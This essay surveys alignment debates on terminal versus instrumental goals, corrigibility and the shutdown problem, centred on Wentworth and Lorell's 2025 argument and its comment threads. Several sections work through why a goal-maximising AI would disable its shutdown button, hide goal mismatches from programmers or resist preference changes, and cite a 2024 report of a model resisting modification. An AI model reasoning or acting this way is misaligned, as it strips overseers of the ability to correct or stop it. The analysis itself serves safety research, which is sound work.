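# Wentworth and Lorell's argument that instrumental goals are friendlier than terminal goals

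## What are terminal goals, instrumental goals and corrigibility?

On 24 January 2025, John Wentworth and David Lorell published *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, a short essay on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. These linked websites publish much of the informal research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to. Wentworth and Lorell argue that when an agent pursues a goal only as a means to something else, the goal comes with limits on side effects and secrecy. They think these limits look a lot like corrigibility, an AI's disposition to let people correct it or switch it off, and suggest that an AI with only such goals would be much safer. The essay is a sketch and contains no theorem or experiment.

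Wentworth and Lorell mainly study the concepts that different minds form about the same world. In *Natural Latents* (2025), they prove that, under certain conditions, an agent can be sure that its internal concepts translate into those of another agent that makes the same predictions.

### Terminal and instrumental goals

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal, or subgoal, is something the agent wants only because it helps achieve another goal, called the parent goal.

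Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave an everyday example in his 2007 essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. Somebody wants chocolate. The supermarket a mile down the road sells it, so they want to drive there, which requires getting into the car, which requires opening the door, which requires having the keys. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the shop, so they order a chocolate pizza by phone instead. They still want chocolate, but they immediately drop every subgoal that was part of getting it from the supermarket.

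Yudkowsky also put the distinction into the language of decision theory. An agent has a utility function U, which gives each possible outcome o a number, and a set of beliefs P(o | a) about how likely each outcome is after each action a. It picks the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

His example is a woman with pneumonia. The outcome scores 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies. Her brother believes that she has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it, so giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. U doesn't include penicillin, so its value comes entirely from P. If the brother came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would fight to keep it away from her, because he would still want her to live. Terminal goals are part of the utility function, and instrumental goals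 also depend on beliefs about what leads to what.

This makes instrumental value a kind of shortcut. A planner who knows that getting into the car usually leads to the shop can aim at getting into the car without recomputing the whole trip. The shortcut sometimes fails, and a sensible planner notices when it does. For example, a planner who wants to drive to the shop won't tear off the car door with a steam shovel, because getting in that way wouldn't help with the drive. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, adds that summing all the instrumental values in a plan gives no meaningful total, because the keys, the open door and the drive all get their value from the same bar of chocolate.

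A person can have several terminal goals, which U combines, so one can outweigh another. A man may want his sister's life saved for its own sake and still refuse to save her if the Earth would fall into a black hole as a result.

### Instrumental convergence

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued that one can often predict a capable agent's subgoals without first knowing its terminal goal. He built on earlier papers by Stephen Omohundro. Bostrom says "final goal" where other writers on this subject mostly say "terminal goal".

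Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligent machine could in principle care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or computing decimals of pi. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

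The machine that computes pi can compute more digits next year if it still exists then. That gives it a reason to keep existing, even if its designers didn't make survival one of its goals. The reason depends only on the goal extending some way into the future.

The same machine has a reason to keep its current goal. If somebody rewrites it to care about paperclips, it will produce far fewer digits, which is a bad outcome by the goal it has now. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity and thinks it is in a sense more fundamental than survival, since software can copy itself and a copy with the same goal would pursue it just as well. He allows exceptions. For instance, an agent might adopt a new final goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify the change, so that they will trade with it. He also limits the argument to final goals, which matters a good deal for Wentworth and Lorell.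 An intelligent agent will routinely want to change its subgoals as it learns more, much as the chocolate buyer did.

Resources are the third case. Matter, energy and computing time can serve almost any project, and a modest goal offers less protection than one might expect. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Having made them, it can spend further resources on checking that there really are 32, and then on checking again. Each check adds less than the last, but so long as the agent has nothing better to do and the resources cost it nothing, it has no reason to stop. (His list also includes better reasoning and better technology, for similar reasons.)

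Bostrom sets out several limits to the thesis. An agent may not find resources worth pursuing if they are hard to acquire, and powerful rivals complicate the thesis in ways he says nobody fully understands. We also can't infer how an agent will seek resources from knowing that it will seek them.

Bostrom's paper ends by warning that it is dangerous to rely on instrumental values to guarantee safe conduct. People might arrange matters so that an agent could best compute pi by promoting human welfare, but it would behave well only as long as that arrangement lasted. Once it expected more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating, its behaviour would change at once. Anyone who argues that instrumental goals are friendly has to answer this warning.

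### Corrigibility

If survival and protection from change help achieve nearly any final goal, a developer who gives a capable AI a slightly wrong goal may find it hard to fix the mistake. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong (2015) named this problem in *Corrigibility*.

An AI system is corrigible, in their sense, if it goes along with its creators' efforts to correct it, even though a rational agent would by default have reason to resist. At a minimum, they ask four things of such a system:

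1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems, so any agent it creates must be corrigible too.

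A later literature speaks of the system's principal, meaning the person or group whose corrections it accepts.

The shutdown problem narrows the question of corrigibility to a single button. The AI should pursue its normal goal until somebody presses the button, and then shut down. Wentworth's October 2023 post *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* briefly explains why an agent that maximises a fixed goal will interfere with the button. The agent ranks its options by how well they serve its present goal. It knows that after a press its future self will stop working towards that goal, and that the goal will fare worse as a result, so it prevents the press.

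A little algebra shows how weak the assumptions are. Let V be the result the agent expects, by the measure of its own goal, if it keeps running, and W the lower result it expects after a shutdown. Let p be the chance that somebody presses the button, and c the cost of disabling it. Leaving the button alone gives (1 − p)V + pW. Disabling it gives V − c. Disabling therefore comes out ahead whenever

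p(V − W) > c.

With V = 100, W = 10 and a 5 per cent chance of a press, the agent gains by disabling the button if doing so uses up less than 4.5 units of value. It can reach this conclusion without fearing death or bearing the programmers any ill will. But it must be able to represent the button and plan around it, which a dishwasher can't do, and it must judge every future by the same fixed goal.

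Replacing the goal raises the same difficulty as shutting the agent down. In an example from LessWrong's reference page *Corrigibility*, an agent that collects stamps expects fewer stamps if its programmers make it collect bottle caps instead. If it learns that they meant it to collect bottle caps all along, it has a reason to hide the discrepancy from them. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, posted on LessWrong in September 2025, reprints a text in which MIRI's researchers say that this reasoning had for years predicted the result of a 2024 experiment, in which the language model Claude 3 Opus resisted a change to its preferences. The experiment shows that a real system can resist modification, but it is much weaker evidence that the system maximises a fixed terminal goal, as the argument assumes.

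### Attempts to add corrigibility to a goal

Soares and colleagues reject the obvious remedy, which is to add a penalty for deception or for blocking the button to the agent's utility function. The agent would still gain from misleading its programmers, so it would look for a way to influence their beliefs that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They think it unwise to build a machine that runs such a search, even if the search fails. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, to counteract the heating coil.

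Another remedy gives the agent a normal goal N and a shutdown goal S, and the button determines which one counts. If the agent can score higher on N than on S, it will accept some loss to keep the button unpressed. If it can score higher on S, it will try to get the button pressed, possibly by behaving so alarmingly that the programmers press it.

So the authors tried to balance the two exactly, with a method of Armstrong's called utility indifference. After a press the agent receives S plus a correction f, which depends on its earlier action a:

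f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a].

The correction adds the utility the agent expected to get if nobody pressed the button, and subtracts the utility it expected to get from shutting down. The agent now expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the button. It shuts down after a press, and it will not give up any of N just to make a press more or less likely.

The agent still has two faults. First, it makes no extra effort to keep its creations under control. If it writes software for heavy machinery on a building site, it will not work to ensure that the machines halt at a shutdown command, because the correction f compensates it for the loss. Second, it behaves as though nobody will ever press the shutdown button. Suppose a coin toss brings the agent 10 units on heads and nothing on tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. Building an arm that presses the button on tails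 is worth 10, because the button then stays unpressed only on heads, and the correction gives the agent the same 10 units when the arm presses it. The paper reports no solution that meets all its requirements.

Work since then has mostly kept the same starting point. In the 2023 post, Wentworth traces the difficulty to the preferences the agent would need. While the button is unpressed, the agent should spend effort to move from a poor result to a good one, but it should spend none to move from either result to a world where the button is pressed, or back. Ordinary indifference cannot produce this pattern, because if the pressed world were exactly as good as each result, the two results would be equally good. The agent instead needs a gap in its preferences, meaning pairs of outcomes that it does not rank at all. However, a clever agent may find trades that get around the gap by changing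 when the button is pressed. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) builds on such gaps by proposing to train agents to have preferences only between courses of events in which they run for equally long. He proves that, under some further conditions, such agents ignore how likely each running time is.

Wentworth proposed his own design in January 2024, in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*. It puts two goal-maximisers inside one AI, each with a veto. One plans as if the shutdown button will certainly stay unpressed, the other plans as if somebody will certainly press it, and neither sees any way to influence which happens. The post acknowledges gaps in the design, including that the AI would not particularly care if its actions happened to kill its operators. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reports little progress on useful, corrigible goals since the MIRI paper, and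 offers a method for turning nearly any goal into a corrigible version of itself.

Each of these designs starts with a goal (or a pair of goals) and then adds corrigibility as a correction, a veto, a restriction on preferences or a transformation. In the text reprinted as *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, MIRI's researchers doubt that any such addition will hold in a very capable system. They call corrigibility "anti-natural" because the same thinking that gets a system round a technical obstacle will also get it round a programmer's restriction. Max Harms, who researches corrigibility, says in an interview with Robert Wiblin that other approaches have tended to treat it as a constraint on other goals, whereas he would make it the AI's only goal.

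In *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* (June 2024), Wentworth and Lorell complained that the usual lists of requirements for corrigibility read like "scattered wishlists" with no single concept behind them. They guessed in a footnote that a subproblem is a fundamentally different type of thing from an outermost objective, and their January 2025 essay develops that guess. Bostrom's argument explains why an agent would protect its terminal goal from correction, but by his own account it does not extend to subgoals, which agents revise all the time. Wentworth and Lorell ask whether the structure of subgoals already contains the corrigibility that others have tried to add from outside.

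## Why would an instrumental goal be friendlier than a terminal one?

Wentworth and Lorell begin with a baker who wants to make one chocolate cake and cares about nothing else. If the oven melts ten minutes after the cake comes out, or the leftover milk ends up on the floor, the baker has lost nothing. The kitchen has milk, eggs and flour but no cocoa powder, so the baker has to get some.

A baker who goes to the supermarket for cocoa to make a cake still needs eggs, milk and an oven. Smashing the eggs in the rush to get the cocoa would make the cake harder to get. The baker doesn't need a separate rule about eggs, because wanting the cake is already a reason to protect them. This is an implicit constraint, meaning a limit on how to pursue a subgoal that follows from the needs of the parent goal and its other subgoals. The baker wants the cake for its own sake, so there are no such limits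 on how to pursue it.

### The cocoa errand in numbers

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a rushed trip gets the cocoa with probability 0.99 but breaks the eggs half the time. A careful trip breaks nothing, but it gets the cocoa with probability 0.90 because the shop has sometimes closed by then. The two risks are independent, and the baker can't replace the eggs.

| Trip | Chance of cocoa | Chance the eggs survive | Chance of having both |
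|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.495 |
| Careful | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

An agent that wants cocoa for its own sake rushes, because rushing raises its chance of getting cocoa from 0.90 to 0.99. An agent that wants cocoa to make a cake goes carefully, because rushing would cut its chance of a cake from 0.90 to 0.495.

The agent that wants cake won't always protect the eggs. If rushing breaks them with probability q, it will still rush whenever 0.99(1 − q) > 0.90, that is, when q is below about 9 per cent. With q back at one half, it will also rush if a neighbour can replace broken eggs more than about 82 per cent of the time. In the comments under their essay, Wentworth and Lorell say they don't particularly expect hard constraints to appear in practice, and they are happy to translate the idea into a market in which scarce things have prices.

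### What the restaurant adds

The second story is set in a large restaurant, where a chef's only terminal goal is the restaurant's long-term success. A customer orders a chocolate cake, so baking it becomes a subgoal.

Unlike the baker at home, who knew exactly what else she would need for the cake, the chef doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow. She therefore has to avoid wasting ingredients or ruining tools she might need for any of a wide range of dishes. Her constraint covers a distribution of possible subgoals, so she has reason to be much more careful with a whisk used for half the menu than with a mould for a dish nobody has ordered in a year.

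She also has colleagues, so if she takes some eggs, she should put the rest back where the other chefs would expect them, or tell them where the eggs are. Suppose telling them takes ten seconds, and there is a one in five chance that a colleague will otherwise spend five minutes searching. Ten seconds of her time then saves the restaurant an expected minute. A chef who wanted only the cake would lose the ten seconds and gain nothing. Wentworth and Lorell therefore get predictability and openness from the same source as care for the eggs, and these properties make the chef's behaviour look most like corrigibility.

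Wentworth and Lorell also use the restaurant to reinterpret instrumental convergence. Almost every dish needs clean plates, counter space and money. By Bostrom's argument about resources, a chef with a terminal goal of baking this cake would seize plenty of all three at the start. A chef who bakes it for the restaurant's sake knows just as well that everyone needs them, so she leaves them available, and she will even clean a counter for the others when she is best placed to do it. Wentworth and Lorell stress that this takes no "special sauce", because it is ordinary reasoning about means.

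### Dropping a subgoal

Wentworth and Lorell base their argument on side effects and openness. It also helps that an agent drops an instrumental goal once it becomes pointless. For example, a baker who plans to go out and buy chocolate will cancel the trip after finding a tin of cocoa in the cupboard.

This matters for the shutdown problem, where an agent's reason to disable its off switch depends on how much better it expects to do by carrying on (V) than by stopping (W). An agent with a terminal goal of fetching cocoa measures V and W in cocoa, so it nearly always expects to do worse by stopping. The baker measures both in cake, so once the tin has turned up, carrying on with the errand adds nothing, V is no greater than W, and there is no reason to give anything up to keep going.

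However, suppose a flatmate calls the baker back because of the tin, but the baker knows that it contains gravy powder. Carrying on makes the cake more likely, so the baker has a reason to ignore the call. The baker would give up the subgoal to serve the parent goal, as the baker understands it, but not just because someone gave an order. Soares and colleagues set a stricter requirement, with no exception for corrections that the AI thinks are mistaken.

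Wentworth and Lorell accept part of this limit, saying that the chef is corrigible only towards other subgoals of the same terminal goal and might happily wrong a taxi driver in another city. In a comment on the essay, Max Harms noted that their restaurant has no owner. He wished they had included one, because he thinks an overall mind that steers the chefs towards the terminal goal is a natural part of the story. Without an owner to defer to, each chef has to judge alone, and possibly wrongly, whether the cake still serves the restaurant.

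### Subgoals and subagents

Harms at first took the essay to be about agents, and partly agreed with it. He argued that a mind that delegates work to agent-like parts needs to be able to stop and change them, and can't watch them all the time, so there will be some pressure for the parts to be corrigible. Wentworth and Lorell replied that he had misunderstood them, and that they meant subgoals rather than subagents. They repeated the distinction when another commenter asked what a subgoal would need to count as a subagent. In their view, corrigibility belongs to instrumental goals separately from whatever pursues them, so one can study it by studying how a problem divides into parts.

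Harms answered that he thinks of corrigibility as a property of agents and doesn't really know what a "corrigible goal" would be. *Corrigibility Transformation* defines a corrigible goal as one that gives an agent no incentive to avoid proper updates or shutdown. The cocoa errand meets this definition if "proper" means "for the good of the cake", but not if it means "at the flatmate's request".

The distinction makes the claim clearer, but weaker as a claim about machines. Suppose the baker sends out a robot trained only to fetch cocoa. Getting cocoa is an instrumental goal for the baker but a terminal goal for the robot, so the robot will walk straight over the eggs, even though keeping them intact is still a constraint in the baker's problem.

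Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski had described this difficulty in *Subsystem Alignment*, an earlier essay on MIRI's website. An agent that builds houses needs a subagent that cares about stairs in the context of houses, not one that cares only about stairs. But if the stair-builder has to carry the entire goal of building a good house, the agent has put a second house-builder inside the first without making the problem any smaller. If the stair-builder has a simpler goal, its easiest way to satisfy the wider system may be to convince that system that the stairs are going well.

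Wentworth and Lorell are fairly hopeful about subsystems that people design in full, or subgoals that an AI sets up explicitly, but they worry much more about subsystems found by a search, as in machine learning. A search for something that makes good pizza may find an optimiser that kneads dough for its own sake, because dough and pizza occurred together in every case the search checked. The optimiser's job is instrumental for the searcher, but its own goal lacks the implicit constraints that come with an instrumental goal.

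### Whether shared ends do the work

Harms objected more directly to the restaurant example. The other chefs work towards the same end, he argued, and the points about predictability and visibility apply only to them. Two agents who know they want the same thing will naturally coordinate and make their actions easy to read. He therefore doubts that the example needs the notion of an instrumental goal.

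A small change to the story supports him. If every chef has the restaurant's success as a terminal goal, they will share the eggs and keep each other informed. If each chef instead has a different cake as a terminal goal, they will fight over the counter. The chefs have subgoals in both cases, since every cake needs eggs, but they cooperate only where they share a terminal goal. Even the baker at home, who has no colleagues, keeps the eggs safe only because the same cake needs both eggs and cocoa.

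In their reply, Wentworth and Lorell shifted the argument's emphasis from the shared end to the constraints. They treat each subgoal as an optimisation problem, together with constraints that stop its solution from interfering with other subgoals. They hope roughly the same constraints will apply to many subgoals of many terminal goals. An agent could then respect those constraints without knowing the terminal goal.

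Harms found this helpful and restated it with his own example, which Wentworth and Lorell endorsed. An agent that wants paperclips has to build factories without ruining its ability to make paperclips. It can check each planned action against the final goal, which Harms calls forward-checking. Or it can limit itself to local, reversible changes that are unlikely to do harm, and make them without checking each one against the final goal. These constraints avoid two problems with forward-checking, which only works if there is a final goal to check against and becomes very demanding when many subgoals run in parallel and their actions combine.

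He still doubted that planners often turn the needs of the final goal into standing constraints, and expected forward-checking to be more common in simple settings. The cocoa calculation is an example, since the agent worked out the chance of a cake for each trip. If most real planning works this way, the friendliness of subgoals depends on the terminal goal always being available, which makes it much harder to discard the terminal goal and keep the friendliness.

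### Competition between subgoals

Knight Lee, another commenter, explained the cake example differently. A higher goal tends to generate several subgoals, and none is important enough to override the others. On this account, subgoals are mild because they compete with one another, and being instrumental doesn't in itself make a goal safe.

The cocoa example fits this well. If the recipe needed no eggs, the constraint would vanish and the baker would rush. But it also matters how the subgoals combine. Eggs and cocoa are complements, so more cocoa can't make up for having no eggs, and neither errand can replace the other. Other subgoals are substitutes. Suppose an hour of oven time earns the restaurant 50 from cakes or 30 from bread. With one oven and enough customers for cake, a chef who cares only about the restaurant's income will stop baking bread altogether, so the bread-baker's subgoal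 gets no protection even though it served the same parent goal.

So Lee's account adds a condition to the argument more than it refutes it. The implicit constraints protect whatever is still needed for the parent goal and hard to get elsewhere.

### The renovation

A third commenter described a head chef who closes a restaurant to add seats and replace its equipment, which stops the other chefs from cooking good food or earning a living until it reopens. The commenter concluded that because progress towards a terminal goal isn't steady, an agent's current subgoals are a poor guide to what it will do over a long period.

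The renovation example separates readiness to stop from limited side effects, which the original essay treats together. The chefs behave corrigibly if they put down their knives when the restaurant no longer needs them to cook. Meanwhile, the head chef obstructs nearly every other subgoal in the building for the sake of the parent goal. An agent with an instrumental goal may therefore be easy to call off and still do a great deal of damage to other people's projects, if it expects the parent goal to benefit in the end.

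The example also mixes two kinds of goal. Cooking good food is a subgoal of the restaurant's success, and the renovation will eventually help the chefs do it. Earning money to stay alive is something the chefs want for themselves. The restaurant's owner has a reason to care about that only if they want the same chefs back after the renovation.

Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter thought well-made subprocesses should be open to shutdown and shouldn't subvert the level above them, but warned against assuming they will have every part of corrigibility. Another commenter replied that those two properties were the original reason for the research.

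### The argument from recursive problem-solving

In May 2026 Wentworth made a new argument for the same conclusion in a comment on Steven Byrnes's post *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026). Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argues that people's ideas of manipulation and corrigibility rest on a confused picture of free will as an uncaused cause. He suspects that these ideas have no "True Name", Wentworth's term for a precise definition that would hold up even when a powerful AI optimised for it. He classes the 2025 essay as an attempt to minimise an AI's impact, and says that such attempts can't distinguish good advice from manipulation, because both change what a person wants.

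Wentworth replies that the best reason to believe in general intelligence, rather than a collection of separate tricks, is in his view that problems divide into subproblems. A natural design for a general mind is then a problem-solver that can pass subproblems to copies of itself. Suppose one copy is working on subgoal A and another on subgoal B. The first could often make faster progress by overwriting the second's subgoal, so that both worked on A. If the copies did this freely, the mind could never finish a complicated task. So a general intelligence of this design must somehow keep its parts from hacking or manipulating one another.

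In the restaurant example, a chef has reasons to leave her colleagues' work alone. According to the new argument, a capable mind must already contain some such protection, or it wouldn't be capable. Wentworth calls the argument "frustratingly non-constructive" because it doesn't identify the protection. He guesses that the protection has one natural form, which humans may use without understanding it. The argument alone doesn't establish this, because many different kinds of protection could meet the same need.

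Byrnes tried to clarify the argument with the example of a wet sweater. Somebody wants to look nice tonight and has ten minutes to dry the sweater. The only way to dry it that fast is to use the dryer's highest heat, which would shrink it. In Byrnes's version of the worry, the part of the mind in charge of drying removes the obstacle by deleting the goal of looking nice. He said this doesn't happen because the mind has no such separate part. He compared planning to looking at a large painting. The eye takes in one patch at a time, but the rest of the picture stays active in the background and shapes how the viewer interprets that patch. In the same way, the wish to look nice stays in the background and affects every idea about drying.

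Wentworth answered that deleting the goal of looking nice wouldn't help to dry anything. The drying planner would do better to take over more attention, and the goal of looking nice would suffer as a side effect. He added that people really do get absorbed in a subgoal, lose sight of what it was for, and carry on in ways that don't help. Byrnes granted that this happens sometimes, because planning is imperfect, but said that the person later notices the failure, feels bad about it and learns to do better. For AI, he concluded only that the system should keep its supervisor's wishes in mind, drop ideas that would offend the supervisor, and learn from its lapses.

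Neither of them offered data on how often people lose sight of their purposes. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky reported that he rarely sees people lose track of plans they devised themselves. This is compatible with Wentworth's observation, because it is much easier to drop an errand that has become obviously pointless than to notice that a somewhat useful one has taken up the whole afternoon.

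The lapses count against Byrnes's picture of a larger goal that always stays in the background. But they also show that a general intelligence can function even if its parts capture each other fairly often. Wentworth therefore can't infer from the existence of capable minds that their parts are reliably corrigible to one another.

Other commenters questioned the design itself. One pointed out that the brain seems to work on subgoals mostly one at a time, devoting most of its capacity to each, and that language models mainly do the same. Another replied that this still leaves the puzzle of what keeps a mind working on an errand from treating the rest of the person as just another tool. For example, a person who needs to buy food will tie a string round a finger as a reminder, but won't seriously consider making themselves vomit to get hungrier and buy more.

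Two further suggestions would explain why the parts get along even if they have no general respect for other agents' goals. A part that discovers a way to hijack others might first protect itself and its copies against the method, until only ordinary evidence and argument could sway them. Or each part might receive a simplified problem, whose options include turning left at the traffic lights but not brainwashing oneself into wanting only to go to the shop. Such a trip planner is harmless because it has no harmful options to choose from. Developers would struggle to limit the options in this way for an AI that has to explain unfamiliar ideas to people. Byrnes argues that such an AI must care about what its listeners end up believing, and their beliefs affect what they want.

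## Would an AI with only instrumental goals leave room for human goals?

The chefs look after one another's eggs because they all work for the same restaurant. An AI and the people around it might share no goal, so Wentworth and Lorell need a further argument before we can expect an AI to treat strangers as a chef treats her colleagues. On the argument so far, the chef has no reason to avoid harming a taxi driver in another city. If the cheapest way to unload a shipment of flour is to block his street all night, she will block it, because his lost fares cost the restaurant nothing.

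### From the kitchen to the whole world

The second half of *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* goes from this chef to a safe AI in a few paragraphs. The argument has roughly these steps:

1. An agent pursuing a subgoal avoids obstructing other subgoals of the same parent goal, but it may still harm anyone outside that goal, such as the taxi driver.
2. Agents with very different terminal goals mostly need the same means.
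3. So an agent that leaves those means available will obstruct few other agents, whatever their terminal goals are.
4. The agent can do this without knowing which terminal goal it serves.
5. So its designers can remove the terminal goal and keep the considerate behaviour.

Wentworth and Lorell call an AI with only instrumental goals generally corrigible. Many people need to use the streets, so a generally corrigible chef would leave the street clear for a taxi driver, even though the driver's fares do nothing for the restaurant. They add that a general-purpose mind must be able to handle subgoals anyway, so giving it an extra kind of goal at the top would be odd. A simple "low-impact" agent only tries not to change much, but they expect this AI to also behave predictably and make it easy for others to find out what it is doing.

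Wentworth and Lorell make their argument conditional on instrumental convergence being strong enough in the world as a whole, but they don't say how strong that is. Bostrom's thesis is that some means help with a wide range of goals. General corrigibility also requires those means to cover most of what each project needs. A violinist needs money, electricity and a room, but also one particular violin, which is of little use to most other agents. An AI could leave the money, electricity and rooms alone and still burn the violin for heat.

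Suppose, for illustration, that each project needs five things, and that each of them has an independent 90 per cent chance of being on the AI's list of common means. The list would then cover all five needs for only 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, of projects. To cover 95 per cent of projects, the chance for each need would have to be about 99 per cent.

### What would the agent do?

One commenter asked what an agent with only instrumental goals would be optimising for, and thought the proposal was too vague for anyone to judge whether such a superintelligent AI would lead to good outcomes. The objection seems right, within limits. A rule against getting in people's way doesn't give an agent anything to do, since the agent could follow it perfectly by doing nothing.

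Another commenter suggested an answer, though they doubted it had merit. They pictured goals as points in a graph, with arrows from each goal to the goals it serves. A terminal goal has no arrow leading out, so if an agent has no terminal goals, every point in its graph must have one. If the graph is finite, following the arrows must eventually lead back to an earlier point, so the graph must contain a cycle. In the simplest case, the agent wants A for the sake of B and B for the sake of A. The commenter compared this to a video game, where a player kills monsters to gain experience and gains experience to get better at killing monsters. A human player also has some basic desire for achievement outside the loop, but a designer might be able to leave that out of an artificial mind.

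A cycle doesn't tell the agent how much to want anything, however. Suppose a unit of A produces k units of B, and a unit of B produces m units of A. If the agent values each only for what it produces, then

v(A) = k · v(B) and v(B) = m · v(A), so v(A) = km · v(A).

Unless km is exactly 1, the only finite solution is that A and B are both worthless. If km is 1, any value is a solution, including a negative one. In practice, a designer might simply make the agent keep repeating the loop. If km is above 1, the agent will have more of both A and B each time. Robots that build power stations to run more robots would be such a loop.

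Wentworth and Lorell instead say, in a reply under the essay, that the central idea is for an agent to act as though others around it are also working towards its terminal goal, even if it doesn't know what that goal is. Knight Lee similarly suggested teaching an AI to see its behaviour as serving a higher purpose it can't be sure about. This would give the AI a reason to be considerate, but it would still need a task. People could supply the tasks, and the AI could treat each request as a subgoal of some unknown parent goal. It would then have to know whose requests to accept, which the essay doesn't specify.

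### Batteries, computers and robots

Harms at first predicted that an agent with only instrumental goals would be fairly easy to make and would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, which are useful for almost any goal. He saw no reason for it to respect anyone with different terminal goals, and asked whether it would let him spend any money it had. He thought that as the agent became more capable, it might well learn to guard its resources from the "pesky monkeys" around it.

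Wentworth and Lorell replied that the agent's constraints would let it convert the universe in this way only if doing so didn't interfere with the subgoals of a wide variety of terminal goals. They accepted that the agent might still build batteries, computers and robots on a large scale, but said it would make them readily available for others to use.

This answers the worry about hoarding better than the worry about conversion. Suppose the AI covers a desert with solar panels and lets anyone plug in. That helps people who want electricity, but not people who loved the desert. The constraints protect the desert only if leaving it untouched is useful for many different goals, which it probably isn't.

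Another question is who gets a scarce resource, such as the last robot, when two people want it. A commenter objected that money was too special an example, so Harms asked about matter and energy. The commenter replied that he generally couldn't use the AI's matter and energy, because the AI would be using them to do what he had asked. He added that he could presumably make it work less hard. This reply assumes that somebody gives the AI its tasks and controls how hard it works on them.

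After the exchange about constraints, Harms called the proposal a neat idea he hadn't thought of before. He still expected constraints to be "either brittle or crippling". He thought a corrigible agent should try to keep its actions reversible, but he couldn't see how to turn this into a constraint that allows normal activity and can't be gamed.

For example, an AI that may never leave less water for others can't even make tea. But if it may use up to 1 per cent of the remaining supply in each step, it can use about 63 per cent of the original supply in a hundred steps.

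Harms would rather give the agent a rough sense of how reversible its actions normally are, and have it stop and check with its principal when it might go outside that range. He thinks the principal keeps a corrigible agent from being paralysed. Wentworth and Lorell's agent doesn't necessarily have a principal, which he considers a major difference from corrigibility. He was most interested in using their idea to generate rules of thumb for corrigible behaviour, or examples for training.

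### Corrigibility as the only goal

Harms had already proposed his own top-level goal in a series of posts introduced by *0. CAST* (Harms, 2024). He argues for "corrigibility as singular target", which means making corrigibility to a principal the only thing an AI wants for its own sake. He thinks obedience, caution, openness and willingness to be shut down all come from this one property. Other useful goals could then be subgoals of corrigibility. A reader who reviewed the series points out that an AI with a second top-level goal might have instrumental reasons to reject corrigibility.

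Harms's proposal is closer to the first half of Wentworth and Lorell's argument than to the second. It still gives the AI a terminal goal, but one that requires a working off switch. Suppose a robot with this goal is out buying cocoa when its principal calls it back, thinking that a tin in the cupboard contains cocoa. The robot may mention that the tin contains gravy powder, but it comes home if the principal insists, whereas the baker had a reason to ignore the call.

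Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, apply the proposal to large AI models and explain how it would change the goals on Bostrom's list. The AI would preserve itself only to remain useful to its principal, and an order to shut down would immediately override this goal. It would help the principal change the AI's goals, and would acquire resources only as the principal directed. The paper proposes a programme of experiments but reports no results.

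Potham and Harms give short examples of corrigible and incorrigible behaviour in their appendix. In one, an agent takes a dictionary from a shelf and puts it back where it found it, much like the chef with the eggs. In another, the principal tells the agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, and the agent gives the unexpired tins to a food bank. They count this as a failure because the agent was optimising for something other than its principal's control. Wentworth and Lorell's agent might well do the same and count it as a success, since nearly everyone needs food.

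The appendix also counts it as a failure if the AI refuses an order to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. An AI that obeys its principal this strictly will leave the taxi driver's street clear only if the principal wants it to. Harms acknowledges that a corrigible AI is extremely vulnerable to misuse, and says that a superintelligent one must answer only to wise representatives. (Potham and Harms also suggest technical limits that would block certain harmful actions whatever the principal ordered.)

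Harms's proposal has technical problems too. He hoped that a nearly corrigible AI would help its developers make it more corrigible, but he was unsure whether this help would outweigh the tendency of capable systems to become less corrigible. He has since abandoned his mathematical measure of corrigibility after finding that it would reward an AI for ruining the world.

### Whose needs count?

A commenter, mattmacdermott, described a night camping in the woods when a friend began playing loud dance music on a speaker. Nobody else was within hundreds of metres, so the others thought it was harmless and funny. But mattmacdermott kept thinking of the squirrels and pigeons that were probably asleep in the trees, and pleaded with the friend to turn it off. The campers could all have agreed that animals need sleep, but they disagreed about which creatures' needs mattered. So mattmacdermott concluded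 that an agent probably still has to care about its neighbours for some reason before instrumental convergence can benefit them.

Lucius Bushnaq agreed that designers can't entirely avoid specifying a goal. A chef's constraints do little to keep the kitchen liveable for cockroaches, and the things people care about aren't useful for every possible terminal goal. But Bushnaq thought designers might need much less precision, because they could aim for any of a broad range of goals instead of a single one. For example, picking out one goal from a million takes about 20 yes-or-no answers, but only about 10 if any of a thousand of those goals would be good enough.

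This seems to me the most plausible version of the proposal, but the designers would still have to get those ten answers right. One concerns which agents to count when working out what "most agents" need. Breathable air now looks like an obvious common need because nearly every person and animal needs it. But computers don't need it, and if AI agents far outnumbered people, a simple head count might leave it off the list.

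### Adversaries

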